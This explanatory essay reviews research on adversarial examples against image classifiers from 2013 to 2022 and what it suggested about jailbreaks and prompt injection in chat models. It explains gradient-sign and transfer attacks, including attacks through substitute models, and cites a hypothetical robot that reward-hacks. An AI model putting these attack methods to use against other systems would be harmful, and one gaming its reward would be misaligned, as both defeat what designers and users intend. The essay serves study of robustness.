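# What image-robustness researchers expected about attacks on language models before 2023

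## What the researchers studied and what counts as an expectation

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker designs to make a machine-learning model err. Between late 2013 and the end of 2022, most researchers who studied such inputs worked on image classifiers, programs that take a picture and output a label such as "dog" or "stop sign". Attackers now also target language models, programs that take text and produce more text, including the chat models that companies offer to the public. Before those chat models arrived, image researchers had made many statements about how widespread the weakness was, how much it mattered and whether anyone could fix it. Some of these statements cover language models, though few of the people who made them had chat models in mind. Judging the statements fairly requires knowing what these researchers studied and how much they claimed.

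### An invisible change

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested the seemingly obvious assumption that a network that labels a picture correctly will give the same label to a copy with differences too small to see. They searched for copies that the network mislabelled, and found one for every picture they tried, on every network they studied. In the best-known case, they took photographs that AlexNet, an object-recognition network, labelled correctly, and altered each one until AlexNet labelled it "ostrich". The altered photographs look like the originals to a person. The average distortion over 64 randomly chosen examples was 0.0065, on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1.

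Random noise reduces a network's accuracy far less than calculated changes of the same size. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to small pictures of handwritten digits until the digits were hard to read, and a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Calculated changes about one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. The calculated changes were harmful because of their direction, and almost no random change points in a harmful direction.

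They also found that the altered pictures fooled networks other than the one they had used to make them, an effect researchers call transfer. They divided 60,000 training digits into two separate halves, trained one network on each half, and altered digits to fool the first network. The second network misclassified 5.9% of the altered digits, against 2.4% of digits with random noise of about the same size. When the researchers enlarged the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1, it misclassified 43%, against 2.7% for noise.

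### The attacker's problem as a formula

Later work mostly states the attacker's problem like this:

$$\max_{\delta:\ \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Here x is the original picture, written as a long list of numbers, and y is its correct label. The perturbation δ (delta) is a list of the same length that the attacker adds to the picture, and f(x + δ) is the output of the model f on the altered copy. L is the loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct label. Training lowers the loss, while the attacker tries to raise it. The expression ‖δ‖<sub>p</sub> measures the size of the perturbation, and ε (epsilon) is the budget, or the largest size allowed. The attacker looks for the change within this budget that makes the model most wrong.

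Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, measure robustness by averaging the worst-case loss over many pictures. Szegedy and colleagues had instead fixed the wrong label they wanted and looked for the smallest change δ that would produce it.

The subscript p selects a way of measuring size, called a p-norm:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

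Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, list three common choices of p. With p = 2, the formula gives Euclidean length. With p = ∞, taken as a limit, it gives the largest change to any single value, however many values change. Researchers also write p = 0 for the number of values that changed, although the formula does not strictly apply in that case.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. With p = ∞ and ε = 8/255, the attacker may therefore move every value up or down by at most 8 steps, about 3% of its range. If the attacker uses the full allowance everywhere, the whole change has a Euclidean length of √150,528 × 8/255, or about 12.2. Changing a single value all the way from 0 to 1 has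 a length of only 1. Small changes to each value can therefore make a large total change to the picture, and their effects can add up to a large change in the output.

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In the Lp threat model, the attacker must start from a given picture and stay within ε of it, and the set of allowed pictures is called a norm ball. This bound defines only what the attacker can do, and its critics doubted that it described any real attacker.

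In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a keynote lecture at a security workshop, Goodfellow (2018) explained that bounding the change lets researchers reuse existing labels. Scoring a model on a new picture requires the correct label y, and asking people to label every attack picture is slow and expensive. If a picture is close enough to a labelled one, researchers can give it the same label. Goodfellow called the usual explanation, that the change should be invisible, a misconception. He wanted ε to be as large as possible without changing what the picture shows, and would have preferred to test on every possible picture if somebody could have labelled them.

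### Searching for the bad input

Most attacks on image classifiers are gradient-based. The gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to the input, and for each of the 150,528 values it tells the attacker whether a nudge up or a nudge down will raise the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest recipe:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

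The method moves every value by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss, which takes only one gradient calculation. With ε = 0.007, it made GoogLeNet, another image classifier, misclassify a photograph of a panda as a gibbon with high confidence. Other attacks use more computation, taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient at each one.

An attacker can calculate this gradient directly only with white-box access, which means full knowledge of the model's parameters. Black-box access usually means the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Researchers used these terms loosely. In discussing how to evaluate defences, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) criticises how often the same word was used for different threat models, and Goodfellow made the same criticism of "black box" in his lecture.

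Keeping a model's parameters secret gives limited protection, because adversarial examples can transfer from one model to another. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), a blog post by Goodfellow and five co-authors, describes an attack that uses this transfer. The attacker sends chosen inputs to the target model and trains a substitute model on the labels it returns. The attacker then uses the substitute's gradients to make adversarial examples and sends them to the target, which often misclassifies them too.

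The same post explains why a worthless defence can look good. Suppose a classifier reports only "airplane" where it used to report "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat". A tiny change to the picture no longer changes the output, so the gradient gives no direction and a simple gradient-based attack fails. But the model still gets wrong every picture it got wrong before, and an attacker who knows about the defence can find those pictures by using a substitute model. Researchers call an attack designed with knowledge of the defence an adaptive attack, and Carlini and colleagues thought that tests against anything weaker had very limited value.

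Adversarial training is a defence in which developers generate attacks against a model while they train it, and teach it the right answers to them. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) formulates this as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the perturbation with the highest loss, and the outer problem is to find the parameters that make this highest loss as low as possible. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a specified attack. Goodfellow pointed out that it is usually an upper bound, because a better attack may lower it. A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget changes the model's answer, but the proof does not cover anything outside that budget.

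### What counts as an adversarial example

The 2013 paper defined an adversarial example as a slightly altered copy of a picture that the model had classified correctly. Many researchers kept this narrow definition, and Serban and colleagues still treated it as the widely adopted one in 2020. Carlini and colleagues note, however, that some papers did not require the model to have classified the original correctly.

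Goodfellow, who says he coined the term "adversarial example" while helping to write the 2013 paper, came to prefer a broader definition, which he and his co-authors introduced in the OpenAI post. It covers any input that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause a mistake, even if the input is not a slightly changed version of an original. His example was a photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which he had composed to confuse a vision model. The model tagged it only as "material". Under this definition, a mistake is a departure from correct behaviour, whatever a human observer might perceive. The attack does not have to succeed, since otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would always be 100%. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) also adopted the broad definition and listed several degrees of freedom an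 attacker might have, from undetectable changes to a given picture up to "unconstrained input", where the attacker may submit anything.

Whether attacks on chat models belong to the subject depends on the definition used. A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection is text placed in a language model's input that overrides the instructions of the application's developer or user. OpenAI acknowledged when it announced ChatGPT that the model would sometimes respond to harmful instructions, despite efforts to make it refuse inappropriate requests.

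Most jailbreaks do not count under the narrow definition. The plain harmful request, which the model refuses, could be treated as the correctly handled original, but the attacker can rewrite it completely, with no budget ε limiting the changes. Under the broad definition a jailbreak counts, provided that answering a request the model should have refused is a mistake. Such a mistake is harder to identify than a wrong label on a photograph of a panda, because what a chat model should refuse depends on its developer's policy, and people disagree about borderline cases. The difficulty remained in 2024, when *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, a study by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, tested language models as classifiers because correct behaviour is clearly defined in that setting.

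So claims about "adversarial examples" from these years vary widely in scope. Goodfellow's statements after 2017 cover jailbreaks by definition, but a theorem about norm balls does not.

### The period and three kinds of statement

Serban and colleagues trace attacks on learning systems back to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues fooled spam filters by altering the e-mails. Goodfellow credits Biggio and colleagues with publishing gradient-based attacks on neural networks earlier in 2013 than Szegedy's group. December 2013 is still the natural starting point, because Szegedy and colleagues' paper named the phenomenon and set off the wave of research on deep networks.

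The period ends in December 2022. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November, according to Wikipedia's *ChatGPT* article, and from then on anyone could try an attack on a chat model before writing an opinion about such attacks. Later recollections are weaker evidence. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (March 2023) reports that the safety community had often assumed the robustness problem would solve itself. That may well be right, but it describes other people's expectations after the fact. Carlini (2022) asks, "Who even is the adversary here?" in his slides *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, which are better evidence of the mood at the end of the period.

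Statements from within the period differ in how much they commit their authors to:

- An explicit forecast states what will happen. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018), in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, expected that security guarantees for machine learning "will almost certainly be grounded in formal verification", that is, in proofs about a model's behaviour. They gave no date.
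- A general claim covers language models by implication. The same article focuses on image classification but holds that its principles apply to "much more general artificial intelligence paradigms". The example it offers is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and text does not come up.
- An agenda item names work that somebody ought to do. One of Goodfellow's closing slides recommends, "Study more problems other than vision". He evidently thought the work worthwhile, but the slide does not predict what it would find.

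Some statements are hard to classify. Another of his slides is headed "Real Attacks Will not be in the Norm Ball", which reads like a forecast, but its caption only warns researchers that the norm ball "is not the real game". It seems fairest to count such a line partly as a prediction about attackers, but not as a prediction about chat models.

### Four views

Four views recur in the literature of these years. The first was that every learned system is vulnerable because the weakness lies in how models learn: Goodfellow and colleagues wrote in 2014 of "fundamental blind spots in our training algorithms". The second was that robustness was an unsolved safety problem, which OpenAI in 2017 considered concrete enough to work on in the short term and difficult enough to need a serious research effort. Gilmer and colleagues held the third view, criticising the prevailing practice on the grounds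 that defences against small perturbations addressed toy games with no specific security concern behind them. The fourth was a hope that defenders would gain ground. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, for example, thought that better tools for verification could help defenders "eventually gain a fundamental advantage". Goodfellow co-wrote all four of these works, so the views hardly belonged to rival camps.

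## The view that every learned system is vulnerable

The broadest of the four views was that any system that learns from examples will have adversarial examples, whatever its design. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, an article about common misconceptions, Goodfellow reported that he and his colleagues had made them "for every model we have tested", including very simple models. Researchers who expected the same of untested models relied on an argument about why models err, a growing list of successful attacks, and theorems about high-dimensional spaces.

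### Many small changes add up

Researchers at first blamed adversarial examples on the complexity of deep networks. A network's output might change so sharply that mistakes sat in tiny pockets, unlikely to be hit by chance but present near almost every possible picture. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that the models were instead too linear.

Consider a classifier that multiplies each input value x<sub>i</sub> by a weight w<sub>i</sub> and adds up the results:

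$$s = w\cdot x = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

A positive score s means one class and a negative score means the other. If an attacker adds δ to the input, the score changes by w·δ. Suppose the attacker wants to raise the score and may move each value by at most ε. The best choice is to move a value up wherever its weight is positive and down wherever its weight is negative:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w), \qquad w\cdot\delta = \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\,\|w\|_1$$

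To lower the score, the attacker reverses every sign.

If a colour picture has 150,528 values, every weight has size 0.01, and ε is 8/255, the aligned change moves the score by 150,528 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 47. If the attacker instead picks each sign at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is ε‖w‖<sub>2</sub>, which is 0.01 × 8/255 × √150,528, or about 0.12. Both changes move every value by the same amount, but the aligned one moves the score about 388 times as far.

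Logistic regression converts such a score into a probability, so a score of 5 becomes 99.3%. The random change might reduce this to 99.2%, while the aligned change, a shift of 47, lowers the score to −42 and the probability to practically zero. Even with ε = 1/255, a single step in an ordinary image file, the aligned change still moves the score by about 6. Differences smaller than that step should not affect a classifier's output, because the file format discards them anyway. They can still change a linear classifier's output if there are enough values, since the aligned shift grows in proportion to the number of values even when the size of each change stays fixed.

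Goodfellow and colleagues thought that deep networks, though not linear, were linear enough to be attacked in the same way. Designers choose components that behave almost linearly because they make networks easier to train. A rectified linear unit, for example, outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input through unchanged. Goodfellow and colleagues also counted the LSTM, a kind of network that people used for text and other sequences, as nearly linear. The loss of such a network should therefore be roughly linear near a given picture, with the gradient in place of the weights. Putting the gradient into the formula above gives the fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack that made a network label the panda a gibbon. The method finds the most damaging change exactly for logistic regression but only approximately for a deep network, so its success on a deep network is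 evidence about how linear that network is.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. The attack raised this to 99% at ε = 0.25. The digits are almost pure black and white, so people can still read them easily after a change of this size. On all ten digits, a deep network of a type called maxout misclassified 89.4% of the altered pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, a similar network misclassified 87.15% at ε = 0.1.

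The linear account also explains transfer, which the theory of tiny pockets does not. If mistakes were isolated points, there would be no reason to expect two networks trained on different data to share them. On the linear account, a change fools a model if it points broadly along the gradient and is large enough, and models that learn the same task end up with similar weights. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues altered digits to fool the maxout network and gave them to a shallow, almost linear classifier. Among the digits that both models got wrong, the shallow classifier gave the same wrong label as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. The researchers concluded that linear behaviour accounted for a significant part of transfer, though not all of it.

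They also tried remedies that should have worked if each network just had its own quirks. They averaged the answers of twelve separately trained networks, but an attack on the whole group still produced a 91.1% error rate. A model that had learned what digits look like, as well as how to label them, had a 97.5% error rate under attack.

The strict form of the linear explanation later failed a direct test. A network of rectified linear units divides the space of inputs into regions and is exactly linear inside each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a picture and its altered copy lie in different regions, and that the network was markedly less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The paper treats this as a refutation of the explanation's basic assumption. However, the network's slope can stay nearly constant along a path that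 crosses many regions, so the result still allows for approximate linearity, which is all the one-step attack needs. The result does make linearity less plausible as the whole cause in deep networks, though the explanation's arithmetic still holds for models that really are linear.

Goodfellow and colleagues themselves found an exception, the radial basis function (RBF) network, which is confident only about inputs close to a stored central point. The one-step attack made a shallow RBF network misclassify 55.4% of digits, but the network's average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, against 60.6% on unaltered digits, so low confidence was a warning of error. The network also generalised poorly, and the deep versions that the researchers tried to train had high error even on their training data. They summarised the pattern as "Models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb." This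 attributes the vulnerability to the kinds of model that are easy to train, which is a narrower claim than attributing it to learning itself. They thought better training methods might eventually solve the problem.

The same reasoning applies to inputs that resemble nothing in the training data, as well as to slightly altered pictures. A linear score keeps growing as the input moves away from the training examples, so the model becomes more confident on less familiar inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 pictures of random noise to a maxout network trained on digits. For 98.35% of them, the network gave some digit a probability above 50%, while an RBF network did so for none. Goodfellow mentions another network that labelled roughly 70% of noise pictures as horses.

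### Other models and other tasks

If almost linear behaviour causes the weakness, it should appear well outside deep learning. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tested this on handwritten digits with five kinds of model:

- a deep neural network
- logistic regression
- a support vector machine, which places a linear boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side
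- a decision tree, which asks a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the input
- nearest neighbours, which copies the label of the most similar training examples

They altered digits to fool each of the five models, then tested the altered digits on all five and on a majority vote among them. The table shows the percentage of altered digits that each model misclassified.

| Model attacked | Neural network | Logistic regression | Support vector machine | Decision tree | Nearest neighbours | Majority vote |
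|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 38.27 | 23.02 | 64.32 | 79.31 | 8.36 | 20.72 |
| Logistic regression | 6.31 | 91.64 | 91.43 | 87.42 | 11.29 | 44.14 |
| Support vector machine | 2.51 | 36.56 | 100.0 | 80.03 | 5.19 | 15.67 |
| Decision tree | 0.82 | 12.22 | 8.85 | 89.29 | 3.31 | 5.11 |
| Nearest neighbours | 11.75 | 42.89 | 82.16 | 82.95 | 41.65 | 31.92 |

Every model was vulnerable to an attack designed for it. The decision tree has no gradient for an attacker to follow, so the researchers had to devise a separate attack for it. Attacks on logistic regression transferred best, fooling the support vector machine 91% of the time and the decision tree 87%.

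Transfer was much less uniform than the paper's conclusions might suggest. Attacks on the other four models fooled the neural network between 0.82% and 11.75% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues' best networks misclassified about 0.8% of unaltered digits, so the 0.82% figure is not evidence of transfer. Transfer was uneven partly because the attack on the decision tree changed the digits far less than the others did, by about 1% on average against 11.5%. The nearest-neighbour model also resisted attacks designed for other models. The experiment supports the claim that every kind of model has adversarial examples, but not the stronger claim that a single adversarial example fools every kind of model.

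Models of the same kind were more likely to make the same mistakes. The researchers trained five models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 digits. More than 94% of the digits altered to fool one logistic regression model also fooled another, and for neural networks the rate was at least 49%. This helps an attacker who can guess what kind of model the target is.

Papernot and colleagues then attacked commercial services from Amazon and Google. They uploaded the digit data, and each service automatically trained a classifier on it without revealing the details of its model. After 800 queries to each classifier, the researchers had trained a logistic regression substitute. Digits altered to fool the substitute also fooled Amazon's classifier 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%. Amazon's classifier turned out to use logistic regression too, but Google had not disclosed its method, so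 Google's figure is more impressive. The paper concludes that existing approaches are "in general vulnerable to systematic black-box attacks regardless of their structure". That conclusion implicitly includes the language models of 2016, although all the evidence came from digits.

In *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, a guest lecture at Berkeley, Goodfellow (2016) presented the same finding on a slide headed "Not just for neural nets". He believed that every existing kind of model was vulnerable, but that neural networks could become more secure than the others because adversarial training worked best on them. Unlike a linear model, a deep network can give a constant answer around each training example and still give different answers to different examples, although ordinary training does not teach it to.

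Other researchers attacked systems that choose actions rather than label pictures. A program trained by reinforcement learning acquires a policy, a rule that selects an action in each situation. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked policies for four Atari games, trained with three widely used algorithms (DQN, TRPO and A3C). They applied the fast gradient sign method to the policies' screen images. Changing each pixel by at most ε = 0.001 was often enough to reduce the score by half or more. That is about a quarter of the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, so saving the altered screen in that format would erase the change. All three algorithms produced vulnerable policies, and DQN's were the most vulnerable. In one of OpenAI's examples from this work, the attack makes a program playing Pong move its paddle down when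 it should move up.

The Atari result shows that the weakness does not depend on training with labelled examples, but the input was still a picture. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked DeepSpeech, a neural network that transcribes speech. They showed that they could take any recording, even music with no speech in it, and make another, over 99.9% similar, that the network transcribed as any phrase they chose. They could also make the network transcribe speech as silence. This was a considerable advance, because the best earlier targeted attack on speech recognition had worked only for phrases that sounded like the original, and its developers had suspected that this was a real limit.

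This attack controlled a whole sentence of output, while an attack on a classifier controls one label. The model took in sound and produced text. Sound, like a picture, is a long list of numbers that an attacker can adjust by tiny amounts. A written sentence can't be adjusted that way, so none of these experiments shows whether models that read text have the same weakness.

### Errors close to almost every point

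Some researchers looked for a proof of vulnerability, because a list of successful attacks cannot show that the next model will fail. They found a proof for an artificial problem. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), better known by its earlier title *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues trained networks to identify which of two hollow spheres a point came from. The spheres had the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, so measuring the point's distance from the centre was enough to solve the task.

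The researchers used spheres in 500 dimensions and trained a network on 50 million points. It made no mistakes on 20 million new points. They then searched for mistakes by following the gradient while staying on the sphere, and found them at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. For comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart. Because the search stayed on the sphere, the attacker had not changed the correct answer or left the data the model was supposed to handle.

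Their theorem relates the error rate μ on the inner sphere to the average distance D from a random point to the nearest error. In n dimensions, with μ no higher than one half, it gives roughly

$$D \lesssim \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.99), for example, is 2.33, because a normally distributed quantity is less than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 99% of the time.

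The proof starts with the arrangement that keeps the errors as far as possible from everything else, which is a single cap around a pole, like the ice around the North Pole. On an ordinary globe, a cap covering 1% of the surface is far from most places. Its edge is at a height of 0.98, where the pole has height 1, and is more than 78 degrees of latitude from the equator.

In 500 dimensions, almost the whole surface lies close to the equator. The height of a random point is approximately normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√500, or about 0.045. The highest 1% of points therefore start at a height of about 2.33 × 0.045, or 0.10. The cap still covers only 1% of the surface, but its edge is now about 6 degrees from the equator, so the average point is about 0.10 away from an error. Any other arrangement of the errors would make this average distance smaller.

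This distance grows very slowly as accuracy improves. Roughly doubling it, from 0.10 to 0.21, requires reducing the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 models with three different designs, and the distances they measured were close to the theoretical maximum for each model's error rate. On this problem, the networks therefore had no particular defect that a clever defence could remove.

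The theorem does not apply to a model that makes no errors, and the researchers trained one, a simple network that squares its inputs, which suits the task. With unlimited training data, it learned a perfect boundary. With only a million examples, it made no mistakes on 20 million random test points, even though well over half of its 500 internal coefficients were wrong. The wrong coefficients cancelled out for ordinary points, but an attacker could search for the rare point where they did not.

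*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a robust solution to the same task, based on distances between points. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about √2 apart, while points on the outer sphere are further apart. If a program links all points closer than a threshold slightly above √2, the inner points form one dense cluster and the outer points stay isolated. A small perturbation does not change this. Adversarial examples are therefore avoidable on the spheres, even though the task is difficult for standard networks.

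### Theorems for any classifier

In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) looked for a result that would apply to a wider range of data and cover even a perfect classifier. They considered a model that divides all possible inputs among its classes and gives one class no more than half of the space. If that class's examples are spread out enough, most of them must lie near a border with another class.

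For data on a sphere in n dimensions, their theorem gives a minimum probability that a random example of the class is either misclassified already or within distance ε of a point with a different label:

$$1 - V\sqrt{\pi/8}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{n-1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\right)$$

V measures how concentrated the class is, and the guarantee weakens as V grows. V equals 1 if the examples cover the whole sphere evenly and 2 if they cover half of it evenly. With n = 500, ε = 0.1 and V = 2, the guaranteed minimum is just under 90% for any classifier. If the class covers only a twentieth of the sphere, V is 20 and the formula gives a negative number, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

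Shafahi and colleagues proved similar results for the cube that contains all images whose pixel values are between 0 and 1. For Euclidean distance, their bound depends on a similar measure of concentration, U. They point out that the bound is weak for the p = ∞ norm, the one researchers used most. At ε = 8/255, the simple version of the bound is about 1 − 5U, which is always negative because U is at least 1. They also give a tighter version that can help when the model assigns a class only a tiny part of the cube, but the theorem is still of little use for attacks with a budget that small.

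Experiments by Shafahi and colleagues also correct a common belief that high dimension by itself makes models vulnerable. They enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. Networks with ordinary training became easier to fool as the images grew. But the researchers proved that the best possible robustness does not change if the size of the perturbation is scaled to match, so the added vulnerability came from the training. They then compared enlarged digits (3,136 values each) with CIFAR-10 photographs (3,072 values each). Networks were far easier to fool on the photographs, with or without adversarial training. The researchers concluded that the greater complexity of the photographs mattered more than the number of dimensions.

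They called the question in their title "ill-posed". Every problem has some limit on robustness, but the limit depends on the data, the attacker's budget and how one measures distance, and nobody knows the true distribution of natural images. They suspected that the limits for complex images were worse than intuition suggests, but the theorems do not establish this.

Theorists continued to prove results of this kind. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that adversarial examples exist for convolutional networks, the standard design for images in these years, when their weights are random. Such proofs show that adversarial examples can arise without any training, but leave open whether training could remove them.

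### Natural data and the shape of the errors

The linear argument and the sphere theorem together suggest that in a high-dimensional space, any model made mostly of linear parts will be vulnerable to small perturbations if it makes any errors at all. The sphere theorem supports this only for data spread evenly over a sphere. For other data, the shape of the error region matters. If 1% of a country's area is water, most houses are far from water when it is all in one lake, but close to it when it is spread across thousands of ponds. The error rate corresponds to the area of water, while an attacker cares about the distance to it. On a high-dimensional sphere, even a single lake is close to nearly every house, so the shape of the error region hardly helps the defender, but this need not be true of natural data.

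Gilmer and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, which vary a great deal in a few directions and very little in most others, unlike points on a sphere, which vary equally in all directions. They constructed a hypothetical error region at the far end of the direction with the greatest variation. The region contained 1% of the digits, and digits were on average 6.59 away from it. A real network with a slightly lower error rate, 0.7%, had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. Geometry did not force the real network's errors to be so close, so Gilmer and colleagues concluded that a better model could be several times more robust without being more accurate. They saw this as a reason for optimism, and noted that adversarial training had already made networks more robust without reducing their error on ordinary pictures.

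This is the strongest evidence against a purely geometric case for universality, and it comes from the paper that did most to promote that case. Later opinion has not restored the stronger reading. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the sphere bound alone probably does not explain adversarial examples in practice.

Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced the weakness to the data. They argued that pictures contain patterns that predict the label well but that people do not notice or use. A model trained only for accuracy will learn these patterns, and an attacker can then alter them without changing what a person sees. Different models trained on similar data will find the same patterns, which explains transfer without appealing to linearity. This account also gives the universal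 view a different basis. Vulnerability would be widespread because people train models for accuracy on data that contains such patterns, and they could in principle change either the training goal or the data.

Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, who proposed excessive linearity as the cause, did not treat the weakness as permanent either. They wrote in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* that future work "may reveal architectures that resist adversarial examples" but can still be trained effectively. They did not know what would happen if the linearity were fixed, and thought an equally troublesome weakness might take its place. They saw universal vulnerability as a strong pattern in existing models with a plausible cause, and left open whether it would last.

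### What follows for a language model

The view covers language models, though mostly by implication. Like the image networks, they consist largely of linear operations with simple nonlinear steps between them. The finding about noise pictures is probably more relevant to chat models than the finding about the panda, because someone writing a jailbreak can compose the whole input and make it unlike anything in the training data.

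A more general argument makes no assumption about linearity or distance. OpenAI's 2017 post explains that defence is hard because a model must produce good outputs for every possible input, although in normal use it receives only a very small fraction of them. This problem is extreme for language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10<sup>94</sup> possible inputs of 20 fragments, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. It would be surprising if a model trained on a tiny fraction of these handled every one correctly. Anyone who held the universal view in 2018 and considered chat models should have expected some inputs to make them misbehave.

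The view does not imply that a slight edit to a harmless sentence will make a language model fail. Shafahi and colleagues proved the closest theorem, which covers attackers who can change only a few pixels but can change them completely, a little like replacing a few words. Its guarantee that such attacks exist weakens as the data becomes more concentrated, and meaningful sentences are a tiny fraction of all sequences of words, so no result about text follows directly from the theorem.

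The theorems also do not specify which mistake the attacker gets. They guarantee a nearby input with some other label, which for a chat model might mean a clumsy answer or a needless refusal. A jailbreak requires the particular output that the developer trained the model to withhold. The attack on DeepSpeech shows that an attacker can sometimes choose the output precisely, but that is an experimental result about one system and does not follow from the geometry.

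A bad input can also exist without being easy to find. Shafahi and colleagues list computational difficulty among the ways a defender might escape their theorems in practice, since adversarial examples could exist everywhere and still be too hard to compute. On images, the gradient had let attackers find them with little computation. The view that every learned system is vulnerable did not address whether an attacker on a chat model would have anything as useful.

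## The view that robustness was an unsolved safety problem

Between 2016 and 2022, several groups of researchers argued that adversarial examples mattered for AI safety. They mostly did so in research agendas, so they were proposing problems to work on more often than making forecasts. They used "robustness" to mean that a system keeps behaving as its designers intended when its inputs are unusual or hostile.

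### Accidents first, attackers later

The best-known early agenda left attackers out. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that comes from poor design. The six researchers worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They asked for experiments on five problems, which they illustrated with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

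- Side effects: the robot should not knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Reward hacking: if it earns reward for seeing no mess, it should not simply close its eyes.
- Scalable oversight: it should do the right thing even though people can check only a little of its work.
- Safe exploration: it may experiment with mopping strategies, but it must not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
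- Distributional shift: it should notice when its surroundings differ from those it trained in, because a method that suits an office may be dangerous in a factory.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists security near the end, among related fields that Amodei and colleagues supported but did not cover. The paper mentions adversarial examples only under reward hacking, as a flaw in a robot's own reward that it might exploit.

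Distributional shift is the closest of the five problems to an attack, since in both cases the model receives inputs unlike its training data, though in distributional shift nobody has chosen them to cause trouble. Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a language model that might output offensive text with high confidence that the text was fine. They did not consider such systems especially dangerous, writing that systems that only give people recommendations usually have limited potential for harm compared with systems that control machinery. They expected all five problems to become more important as AI advanced, but did not say when.

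Eight months later, in February 2017, an OpenAI post extended the subject to deliberate attacks. Goodfellow wrote it with Nicolas Papernot, Sandy Huang, Yan Duan, Pieter Abbeel and Jack Clark, and they asked machine-learning researchers to design defences, partly because someone could put paint or stickers on a stop sign so that a self-driving car read it as a different sign. They also argued that adversarial examples let researchers start on a version of the AI safety problem at once. People usually associated safety research with the distant problem of making agents far more intelligent than humans behave as their designers intend, but adversarial examples showed that simple algorithms already behaved in unintended ways. The post discusses image classifiers and game-playing programs but not language models.

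The two documents differ mainly in what they count as a safety problem. One definition covers only accidents, so attacks belong to another field because someone causes the failure on purpose. Under the other, safety means that a system does what its designers intended, and attacks are a quick way to find where it doesn't.

Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, took the broader approach in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presented a set of small simulated worlds for testing programs that learn by trial and error. They classed a safety problem as one of specification if the reward the program receives differs from what its designers want, and as one of robustness if the two match but the program still fails. They counted adversaries and distributional shift as robustness problems.

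In September 2018, DeepMind's safety researchers started a blog. Its first post, by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, divided AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance (monitoring and controlling systems while they operate) (Vika, 2018, *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*). *How DeepMind Plans to Build Safe AI* (2018), which reposts the opening, gives the general aim as designing systems that "reliably function as intended". A system that fails by accident or that an attacker can fool does not meet that aim. The three categories apply to any AI system, so they implicitly cover language models, but they are not predictions about them.

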